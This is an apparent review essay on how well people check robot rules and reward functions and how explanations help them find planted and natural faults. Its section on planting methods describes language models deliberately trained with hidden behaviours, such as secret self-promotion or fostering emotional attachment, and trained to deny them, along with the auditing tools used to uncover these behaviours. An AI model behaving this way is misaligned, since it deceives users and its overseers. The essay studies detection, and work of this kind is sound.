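The robot with the flag on (9, 9) shows how this can happen. If it moves only up or right, it has 12,870 routes to the flag, of which 7,970 obey the rule by avoiding (5, 5). The opponent catches the robot on 6,272 of these. Yet someone asked to draw three winning routes can quickly do so by keeping to the edge of the grid. All three routes obey the rule and win, so they look like good evidence that the rule is valid. But it is valid only if every route that obeys it wins, so a single losing route refutes it, however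 many winning routes someone draws. Hurley and colleagues suspect that asking for winning routes also drew people's attention away from losing ones.

The pattern could also have a more mundane cause. In the unchecked group, someone could draw a losing route that broke the rule, conclude that the rule was invalid, and be right by luck. Correct verdicts on invalid rules would then be associated with bad routes even if good routes misled nobody.

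One participant used a better search method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for such cases, where a robot meets the requirements but defeats their purpose. They also suggest having software find them. Signal temporal logic can measure the margin by which a route satisfies a rule, so a program could pick out routes that barely satisfy it.

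### Who counts in the score

Hurley and colleagues excluded 12 of the 55 people from the analysis: four who had been thinking aloud and eight whom they judged to have given up. They defined the signs of giving up after the experiment and used different signs for different groups. In the control group, the sign was spending less than one minute per question, while in the other groups it was spending less than two minutes per question, giving several nonsensical routes or repeatedly using a "give up" button. Four of the eight came from the control group and only one from the group with checked routes.

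If those eight were guessing, they would have scored about 50%. Including them would lower overall accuracy from 65% to about 63% and widen the gap between the control group and the checked group from 5 points to nearly 7. So the exclusions probably made rules look a little easier to check than they are, and may have slightly reduced the measured benefit of drawing routes.

The scoring of guesses may have biased the result in the other direction, against the checked group. People in that group could give up on a single question after three failed routes, but then had to guess. The researchers marked all eight of these guesses, out of 160 answers, as wrong. If half were right, the group's score was about 2.5 percentage points too low.

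Excluding people who don't try is reasonable for testing whether a careful reader can check a rule, but less so for testing whether users will catch faulty rules. Bored or overwhelmed users of a real robot also give up, and the robot then runs on whatever rule it has.

### Correcting for guessing

Accuracy of 65% sounds much better than 45%, but the people who scored 65% had fewer answers to choose from. The correction for guessing from the test of language models' objectives, which assumes that people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, allows for this:

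$$\frac{0.45-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx0.18,\qquad \frac{0.65-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.30$$

By this calculation, people knew the answer for fewer than one in five rules in the capture-the-flag experiment and three in ten in the later one. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and it would shrink further if the eight people who gave up were included at 50%.

The assumption about guessing is doubtful for the earlier experiment, where people favoured "valid". Someone who answers "valid" whenever in doubt is right half the time there, rather than the assumed third. With 0.5 as the score from guessing, the correction gives −0.10, but the share of answers known can't be negative. The true share may well be lower than 0.18, but it depends on how people guess, which we can't tell from accuracy alone.

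### The mix of valid and invalid rules

The score also depends on how many of the rules are valid. Suppose that a person is right about 70% of valid rules and 30% of invalid ones. If half of the rules are valid, accuracy is

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3=0.50$$

and if nine in ten are valid, it is

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$$

This person approves 70% of valid rules and 70% of invalid ones, so the verdicts carry no information and *d′* is 0 in both cases. The second score, 66%, still looks slightly better than the 65% that Hurley and colleagues' participants achieved. Correcting for guessing doesn't help, because it turns 66% into 0.32, as if the person knew almost a third of the answers.

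A researcher could therefore make written rules look easy to check by including few invalid ones, especially if readers tend to approve rules. Using equal numbers of valid and invalid rules avoids this problem. Reporting accuracy separately for each group also avoids it, whatever the proportions. Real collections of rules may contain few invalid ones, so an inspector who tends to approve rules could have an excellent record for years.

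The evidence for that bias is mixed. The bias was large in the capture-the-flag experiment, but Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. Their experiment produced about 430 answers, compared with about 1,860 in the earlier one, so it could have missed a moderate bias, though probably not one as large as before. Having only two answers to choose from may also have mattered, because participants who felt that something was wrong no longer had to decide what it was.

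### Where readers go wrong

Low scores don't show what people misunderstood. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for specific misreadings of linear temporal logic, the simpler language without numbers that the shopping robot's rule uses. They began after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist introducing the logic made a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed.

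Greenman and colleagues let 90 students write trick questions for one another, then used the most productive ones in three further surveys of 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of their answers wrong when turning formulas into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when turning English into formulas.

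Several of the errors are directly relevant to rules for robots. Half of the 57 students thought "red until blue" was satisfied even if blue never comes on, and two of the researchers made the same mistake. These readers would not notice that the shopping robot breaks its rule if it stays in the shop and never buys anything, because the rule requires it to pay at some point. Others thought red has to go off when blue comes on, which the formula does not require.

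When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out an "always", which is also the main fault in the shopping robot's rule. When they read formulas, they more often made the opposite mistake and added an "always" or "eventually" that was not there. If an author forgets the "always" and a reader mentally supplies it, they will agree about the rule but both be wrong about what the robot may do.

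This might explain some of the approval of invalid rules, because a reader who supplies a missing "always" believes that the rule forbids more than it does, and so is less likely to notice the losing plans it allows. Siu and colleagues prefer a more general explanation, that people lean towards approval. They reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' questions about whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula, and found some signs that people did worse when the sequence did not satisfy it. But the two most common misreadings in those questions make formulas easier to satisfy, so they would produce wrong "yes" answers even among people with no leaning towards approval.

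One formula states that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Eight answers described it as a light that blinks forever, but the formula also permits a light that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues interpret this as a kind of confirmation bias, in which people think of one case that fits and look no further. They suggest that these people might have avoided the error if they had also been asked to give one sequence that satisfied the formula and one that did not. Hurley and colleagues' experiment is only a partial test of this idea, because participants did not have to give a route that broke the rule.

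A follow-up, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, confirmed that the task matters a great deal. Across five surveys, people were wrong about 2% to 27% of the time when they judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula, 16% to 48% when they described a formula, and 21% to 66% when they wrote one. At a symposium on the version of the logic for finite sequences, the researchers who attended got 8%, 20% and 34% wrong on the same three tasks. Some of them tried to state that a red light is on exactly once and wrote

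$$F(\text{red}\wedge X(G\,\neg\text{red}))$$

The light comes on at some point and stays off afterwards, but it could also have been on before. Fourteen people across the surveys made this mistake.

### Replies in defence of written rules

These people may have had too little training. Most of Siu and colleagues' participants learned the notation minutes before the test, whereas someone in charge of checking a robot would normally have more experience. Training does help people read formulas. One class of students who had attended a lecture on linear temporal logic correctly answered 92% of the questions in Greenman and colleagues' original survey. brownplt's *LTL Tutor*, an online course from the same research group, now offers practice aimed at the known misreadings.

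It is less clear whether training helps people validate rules. Siu and colleagues describe 1990s studies of computer scientists who used Z, another formal language. Short courses helped them read Z but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience were the best predictor of accuracy. People who use formal methods professionally may also have little practice at validating rules. They write rules or have software prove that a system obeys them, and seldom search by hand for a plan that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose.

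Defenders can also object, with good reason, that the task was artificial. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote every rule in absolute coordinates because the task would otherwise have been trivial. A rule such as "Always stay more than one square from an opponent" almost restates the aim of the game, and most people would surely approve it correctly. The experiments show that people struggle with rules written in terms far removed from what they care about. Engineers who can choose their own terms may avoid much of this difficulty. However, rules that a program learns from data are often full of numerical thresholds, and these are frequently the rules that researchers describe as interpretable.

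In other respects the games were easier than real work. Participants knew exactly what the robot should achieve, the opponents stood still, and everything fitted on one screen. Hurley and colleagues argue that people who cannot check a simple aim will do worse with a harder one. That is plausible but not certain, because a driver knows far more about roads than these participants knew about the game. The stakes also differed from those of real work. A correct answer earned 67 cents in one experiment and two dollars in the other, and a wrong answer harmed nobody.

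Each experiment was also limited to a single session. Hurley and colleagues based their method on education research, which finds that students tend to learn more when they actively work on problems, but much of the evidence for strong effects comes from courses lasting a semester or longer. They call for studies over several sessions.

In these games "win" has an exact meaning, so a program could check whether a rule guarantees a win without a human reading it. Hurley and colleagues accept this, but they needed a precise aim to be able to mark the answers. For real robots, people are needed exactly when nobody has managed to state the aim precisely. *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes a similar point about computer programs, that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct.

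Both experiments also lacked a no-explanation control. Everyone saw the rules, so the results show how well people check rules, but not whether reading them works better than an alternative such as watching the robot for ten minutes. A rule that people judge correctly 65% of the time might still be the best available evidence.

### Restating rules in plain language

Software can help people check a formula by translating it back into English. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, built a system in which a language model turns a user's requirement into signal temporal logic, a second step restates the formula in English, and the user accepts or corrects it. In one example, a user wants a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses "eventually" instead of "always", and the restatement shows that the blind would need to be closed only at some point in that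 time. The user objects, and the next formula is correct. With this feedback, strong models' accuracy rose from about 89% to between 98% and 99.2%, and Ye and Yin report that a study of 280 user sessions also supports the method.

The tasks are different, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that English text was no better than formulas. Ye and Yin's user compares two short sentences about the same blind, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to work out what a set of conditions would allow on a map. Restating a rule exposes the translator's errors but is much less useful for finding errors in the user's own thinking. Someone who asks that the robot "does not leave until it has paid" will read the same words back and accept them. Ye and Yin point out that acceptance does not prove that the formula matches the user's intention.

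### Judging runs instead of rules

People are better at judging a single sequence than at reading or writing a formula, so several researchers have proposed that users not read formulas at all. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the user only labels possible runs of the system as acceptable or not. The program keeps a list of every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the labels so far. It takes its current best guess and another formula from the list, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user about that run. The answer eliminates at least one of the two. The program stops when no formula left on the list differs from its best guess on any possible run.

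Suppose a delivery robot should follow every pickup with a delivery, with no second pickup in between, but the program's best guess so far is only that a delivery must come at some point after every pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects it, and the program switches to the stricter rule. People in the route-drawing experiment had to invent such cases themselves.

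Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules. The thorough version identified all of them, after an average of about 16 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments that limited which sequences could occur. But the labels were error-free and came from a program. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work.

A single wrong label could eliminate the intended rule, because the program permanently discards every formula that conflicts with a label. If a person labels each run correctly with probability $a$, independently, the intended rule survives 16 labels with probability $a^{16}$. That is 72% for someone who errs 2% of the time and 26% for someone who errs 8% of the time, the rate at which the symposium's researchers misjudged sequences. People who compare a run with their own wishes may do better than people who compare it with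 a formula, but nobody knows by how much. *CEDAR* (2026), which learns rules for agents in Minecraft from examples of their mistakes, has the same weakness. One of its authors supplied all the examples for the published rules, and the paper warns that an incorrect example can teach the agent the wrong rule.

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) had users rate concrete scenarios chosen to distinguish between candidate expressions that a language model had written. Users did significantly better than when they saw the expressions themselves, and the method helped them notice when none of the candidates was right. Prasad and colleagues also warn that people tire of answering even simple questions and make more mistakes as the questions accumulate. For ordinary program code, *Intent Formalization* reports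 that asking programmers about specific test cases raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. That result comes from an experiment with only 15 programmers, by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*.

In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants showed what they wanted by arranging objects, and also wrote down the rule they had in mind. They tended to agree that the rule a program inferred from their arrangement captured their intention, and to disagree that their own written rule did. These are ratings, with the usual drawbacks, but a bias toward their own work would not explain why participants rated their own rules poorly.

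Checking a learned rule against random runs is a poor substitute for asking well-chosen questions. Roy and Huang also tried a faster version of their program, which stops after comparing a few rival rules and often ends with the wrong one. This happened 135 times in the simulated environments. Sixty random runs exposed 3 of these wrong rules, and 300 exposed 21. The rest disagreed with the intended rule on at most 0.2% of random runs, so a user could watch the robot for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

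Even the thorough version asks only about runs that can occur in the environment it is given. If that environment contains grass and dirt but no lava, a rule that forbids lava and a rule that permits it give the same result for every possible run, so the program treats them as equivalent and discards one without asking the user.

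## Comparing planted faults with faults that arise by themselves

An explanation that helps people find planted faults is useful to a developer only if it also helps with faults that nobody planted. At minimum, the explanation that does best on planted faults should also do best on natural ones, so that experiments pick the right method. Ideally, the gain would also be about the same size, so that a developer could expect a rise like the one from 57% to 90% that Olson and colleagues measured in Space Invaders. The relevant studies with people looked at computer code, written summaries and image classifiers, and none used a faulty reward or norm.

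### How planted and natural faults differ

Researchers usually plant one fault per system. An engineer's reward function may combine several, such as a missing penalty for lava, too small a penalty for grass and a bonus that the robot can collect twice. Suppose a reader notices each of these three errors with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. The chances of noticing at least one and of noticing all three are

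$$1-0.7^3\approx0.66,\qquad 0.3^3\approx0.03$$

People would reject this reward about twice as often as a reward with one error, but would hardly ever correct it completely. Experiments with single faults may therefore underestimate how often people detect a faulty reward and overestimate how often they fully correct it.

Planted faults also tend to be strong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal switched its answer to the matching class in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if this happened in fewer than 10%. These thresholds make it clear which classifiers are faulty, but they exclude a classifier whose answer switches in 40% of cases, which would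 also be a concern in a hospital.

Researchers must be able to describe a fault to plant it and score people's answers. Rachum and colleagues' catalogue of grid-world faults, for instance, gives each fault a definite cause. A fault that arises by itself may have no short description. If twenty weights in a reward are each slightly off, the robot may be a little too hasty almost everywhere, and someone who reads through the weights won't find one that looks wrong.

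Researchers who plant a fault often know what the explanation can show, and they may pick a fault that suits it. Olson and colleagues' blind agent, for example, suited the images they used as explanations. But researchers can also make planted faults unusually hard to find, as OpenAI did with bugs in code.

### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in Python code written by ChatGPT. Like an explanation, a critique is extra information that should help a person find an error, although it doesn't explain a program's objective.

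Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear error. Contractors then compared critiques of the same code. They knew what the bug was but not whether a person or a model had written each critique.

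With inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The models also caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. With natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. They also preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones 60% of the time.

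The smaller margin on natural bugs might suggest that planted ones exaggerate the benefit. However, the natural bugs in this set were also easier to find and less severe, and a person had already caught every one of them. The set therefore left out any bugs that people tend to miss. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter:

| | Share of all natural bugs | Share of bugs already caught | Hit rate without explanation | Hit rate with explanation |
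|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 50% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Hard bugs | 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Across all natural bugs, the explanation raises the hit rate from 50% to 72.5%. A researcher who tests it only on bugs that an unaided reviewer has already caught will measure a rise from 68% to 80%, about half as large. So testing on known natural bugs can understate the benefit of an explanation that helps mainly with bugs that are hard to find.

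McAleese and colleagues also studied natural errors that nobody had caught. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and 24% of the time decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some contractors may have accepted a mistaken criticism.

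In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. ChatGPT had written both, so the errors were natural, and tests had already shown which solution worked, so nobody had to notice the errors first. An early version of the critic did not help the contractors significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for it, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution and the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Today's much stronger models might well do better. Still, how much a critic helped with natural errors depended on how the researchers had collected those errors.

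Planted faults can affect how a tool is developed as well as how it is tested. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and in practice it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among them. Similarly, a developer who refines an explanation using planted lava faults could end up with one that helps people detect few other kinds of fault.

### Flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) included planted and natural flaws in the same experiment. People read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The same model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw they tried to make hard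 to detect.

The criticisms helped people find about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. People reported at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, whose flaws were natural, compared with 54% without the criticisms. The criticisms therefore seemed to help with natural flaws as well as planted ones.

A reported flaw may not be real, and someone who reads eight criticisms may adopt a bad one. Saunders and colleagues used the planted flaws to check for this. The people who wrote the misleading summaries had recorded the flaw they intended. Readers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help, with a standard error of 5 percentage points on each figure. These writers also judged the other flaws that readers reported, and considered 73% valid when readers had no help and 71% when they did. So readers with help were not simply adopting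 more bad criticisms.

In the same misleading summaries, the number of valid flaws people found per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with criticisms, but the number that Saunders and colleagues count as both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, which could easily be chance. If "novel" means that the summary's author had not planted the flaw, the criticisms helped people find the planted flaw much more than accidental ones in the same text.

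### Faults without a warning

Researchers who plant a fault can tell participants what to expect, but participants get no warning of a fault that arises by itself. Two studies of image classifiers suggest that explanations are less useful without such a warning, although both studies used planted faults.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's answers and heat maps showing which parts of each photograph had influenced the answer. One classifier had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. Most testers noticed that its heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but they did not convincingly reject it. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier on a five-point scale. With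 three types of heat map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for this classifier and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. The testers rejected classifiers with other planted faults, but mainly because the answers were visibly wrong.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants saw heat maps, scores for how much particular concepts mattered, the most influential training images, or only the classifier's answers. None of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifier conclusively, and only the concept scores led warned participants to do so.

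Even that success may come more from suspicion than from better judgement. With concept scores, the warning lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 3 to 2 and that of the sound one from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, however, and could hide a small change. Concept scores also require someone to name the concept in advance, which is difficult for a fault that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of some explanations' ability to reveal unknown signals.

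*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems, provides a little evidence about warnings and natural errors. Clinicians reviewed a language model's answers to medical questions, and 80% of the answers were wrong. A medical resident who reviewed every question agreed with 69% of the first 149 answers, before the clinicians were told that the set was unusually hard for the model. After learning that the model got only 20% right, the resident agreed with 58% of the remaining 170. Nine other clinicians, who divided the questions between them, agreed with about 54% both before and after the warning. The warning came partway through and was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the resident's change.

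### The method of planting

The way researchers plant a fault can change the result, even if the fault stays the same. The evidence comes from language models with planted behaviours, which researchers call model organisms. Software investigated the models in these studies, so the results show how the faults differ but not how well people would detect them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models. Some of these behaviours are much like misspecified objectives, such as subtly promoting the model itself or secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were also trained not to admit to the behaviour, and the more thorough version of this training made the behaviours harder to find.

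The investigator was an AI agent that chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. On the easier models trained on documents, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. A researcher who had used only one kind of model would therefore have reached a conclusion about the tools that didn't hold for the other kind.

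The most successful tool had each model continue many pieces of plain text instead of answering in a chat. The investigator used it to find the behaviour in up to 87% of attempts on models trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. This makes sense because documents are plain text, so the method happened to suit the fault, as with the Space Invaders images.

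Narrow training can also leave traces that reveal the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after such training, using the first few words of random web pages. They then added the average difference to a trained model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI investigator with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. A model that learned a bad goal from broad, varied training might have no such traces.

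*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods of planting three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. Because some methods might produce stronger behaviour than others, the researchers adjusted the training until each model showed its behaviour about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours with a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. It succeeded 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the altered model's ordinary training data, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises. It succeeded 16% of the time when the altered model had learned the behaviour by imitating a different altered model.

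These were very small language models, and the planting method that made a behaviour easiest to find depended on the behaviour and the underlying model. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the planting method by adjusting results by a fixed amount.

Planting can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the fault. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two of the cake-baking models. Both show the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one repeats itself when answering ordinary questions. A person who rejected that model for its repetition would count as having found a fault, despite learning nothing about the false facts.

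Wang and colleagues propose checking whether an altered model has kept its original knowledge, conversational ability and style of reasoning. They planted three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and examined 163 models that had acquired the planted bias. A tool that reads internal activity recovered more about the racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It recovered less about a gender bias from models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Making a planted fault more realistic therefore doesn't always make it harder to find. These are only correlations, so something other than the loss of abilities may explain them.

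Researchers disagree about how to plant faults more realistically. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary chat made a model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to average the altered model with the original one:

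$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

Here *W* stands for the numbers inside the network, and *q* runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully altered one). In a model with a planted bias about age, lowering *q* raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The bias was about as frequent at a *q* of 0.8 as at 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare for the researchers' purposes. Those weaker versions could still be used to find out how strong a fault must be before people notice it.

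### The case for planting

Researchers know where the planted faults are, but even experts may be unable to agree on which natural faults are present. The clinicians who reviewed medical answers for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer. In a set of arguments about surgery, the two reviewers agreed that 598 of 2,383 sentences were flawed and disagreed about another 479. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which critique of an unmodified answer was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug.

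An unreliable key makes people look worse at the task than they are. Suppose half of the systems are faulty and the key is wrong about a random share *e* of them. If *H* and *F* are the true hit and false-alarm rates, the measured difference between them is

$$H'-F'=(1-2e)(H-F)$$

If the answer key is wrong 20% of the time, someone with a true hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% appears to have rates of 68% and 32%. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. Any improvement from an explanation shrinks in the same proportion, so a study could miss a real benefit.

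Planting faults gives every explanation method an equally difficult test and makes experiments easier to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tools. People can't search for the same fault twice without being influenced by the first search, but researchers can give a planted fault to new participants years later. The developers of a real product will normally have fixed a known fault by then.

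Natural faults may also be rare. If one robot in 50 has a faulty reward, a researcher would have to examine about 1,500 robots to find 30 faulty ones, and would still miss any fault the examination could not reveal.

### Making the two easier to compare

Both *AuditBench* and *The Model Organism Lottery* recommend testing each tool on faults planted in several ways. Researchers need to report the results for each way separately, because an average over document-trained and conversation-trained models would suggest a small benefit on both, when the benefit was moderate on one kind and almost zero on the other. To plant faults in a reward function, researchers might delete a penalty, change a weight, or have the agent learn the reward from misleading examples.

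A separate team should choose which faults to plant, without knowing which explanation the faults will test. People who know the explanation may choose faults that it reveals well or, as OpenAI's contractors did, faults that a similar tool tends to miss. The team should know how such systems usually go wrong, so engineers who have designed rewards would be better candidates than the explanation's inventors.

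Participants also need to see systems without faults, and an untouched original may not be a fair comparison. If planting a fault leaves traces or damages the system, people could learn to recognise tampering instead of faults. A better comparison is a system that has gone through the same process with harmless content, such as a robot retrained with a correct lava penalty. McAleese and colleagues used software to check that their inserted bugs were not trivially easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their investigator could discover a real problem already present in the underlying model, which their scoring would treat as a wrong guess.

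None of these steps replaces a test on natural faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that existing evaluations might not transfer to real situations, but it proposes a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets that researchers would also design on purpose. *FindTheFlaws* includes some natural errors. Experts and language models deliberately introduced the errors in three of its five datasets, while the errors in the medical answers arose when a model tried to answer correctly. The fifth dataset is a mixture, because the researchers asked models to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Recchia and colleagues used the collection to test language models, but it could also be used in experiments with people.

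The published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined could be a first source of natural faults in reward functions, but there are only nine of them, which is too few. If people detected 60% of the faults, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points with 30 faults and over 30 points with nine.

Comparing the benefit on planted and natural faults takes even more data, because the researcher has to measure four hit rates, with and without the explanation for each type of fault:

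$$(H_{\text{with}}-H_{\text{without}})_{\text{natural}}-(H_{\text{with}}-H_{\text{without}})_{\text{planted}}$$

With 100 independent judgements for each rate and hit rates near 50%, the margin of error on this difference is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes 400 judgements for each rate. The researcher should also record how each natural fault was discovered, and report results separately for those that an unaided person had already found.

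## Crowdworkers, trained participants and practitioners at work

How useful an explanation seems also depends on who receives it. Crowdworkers and engineers differ in what they know about the task and the system. They may also differ in how closely they read, what they gain by being right, and whether they expect to find anything wrong. Studies with lay participants can therefore overstate or understate the benefit for practitioners.

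Suppose that people find a share *b* of faults without an explanation and that a share *u* of them are able to use the explanation. Suppose also that it reveals to those people a share *r* of the faults they would otherwise miss. The hit rate then rises by

$$(1-b)\,u\,r$$

Suppose *r*, the share of otherwise missed faults that people find when they can use the explanation, is 60%. If engineers find 70% of faults unaided and 90% of them can use the explanation, their detection rate rises by 16 percentage points. Lay participants who find 20% unaided have more room to improve. Their rate rises by 24 points if half of them can use the explanation, but by only 5 points if 10% can.

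### What people know and expect

Knowledge of the task helps people notice when an explanation is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately wrong explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Novices may also be less likely to check an AI's recommendations. In *Show Me How* (2025), 65% of informed users consulted visual explanations to do so, compared with about 29% of novices.

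Some researchers choose participants for how much they know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. The participants knew the basic terms but mostly could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on the explanations. Each of five groups had 25 people, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers rejected 47% of the wrong ones and 39% of the right ones. Those who also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning rejected 45% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones, so they accepted more right answers but caught no more errors. People who saw arguments both for and against each answer rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones. With about 100 wrong answers per group,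 the rise from 47% to 53% could easily be due to chance.

Knowledge of the system also matters, but it may not be enough. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 14 computer science students and 7 professionals to look for problems in a model that predicts Californian house prices. Weber had planted two faults in the data by replacing some income figures and swapping the labels of longitude and the number of households. After the swap, latitude still looked very important but longitude did not, which makes little sense for a location. Participants used LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Two people found a fault using SHAP and one found a fault using LIME, although participants generally rated their understanding of the model highly.

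The study had no condition without the tools, and three successes are too few to compare students with professionals. Weber suspects that experienced users mainly use such tools to confirm problems they already have in mind. They may use lists of reward weights the same way.

Warnings and payment do not make up for missing knowledge. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) warned business professionals that an AI often made mistakes in data analysis, asked them to look for mistakes and paid them for finding some. The professionals still struggled to detect serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot.

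### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Experiments with practitioners doing their own job are rare, but two teams studied the same three professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer. A model gives every order a risk score. The retailer automatically approves low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, and the analysts review most of the rest. The analysts were looking for fraudulent orders, not faults in the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether explanations help people detect misspecified objectives.

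In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the details of each order, then added the model's score, and then explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar tool for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they suggested fraud and in green if they did not. Half of the orders were fraudulent. The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation.

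In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with new orders and a more realistic design. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they normally do. They also used 500 orders per condition instead of 200 or 300, and added two sets of fake explanations. One set listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

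Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They estimated that a legitimate order of $100 is worth $400, because the customer will probably buy more later. Rejecting it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in later purchases. Approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs $300, including penalties and the further fraud it may attract. The measure, which they call percent dollar regret, is then

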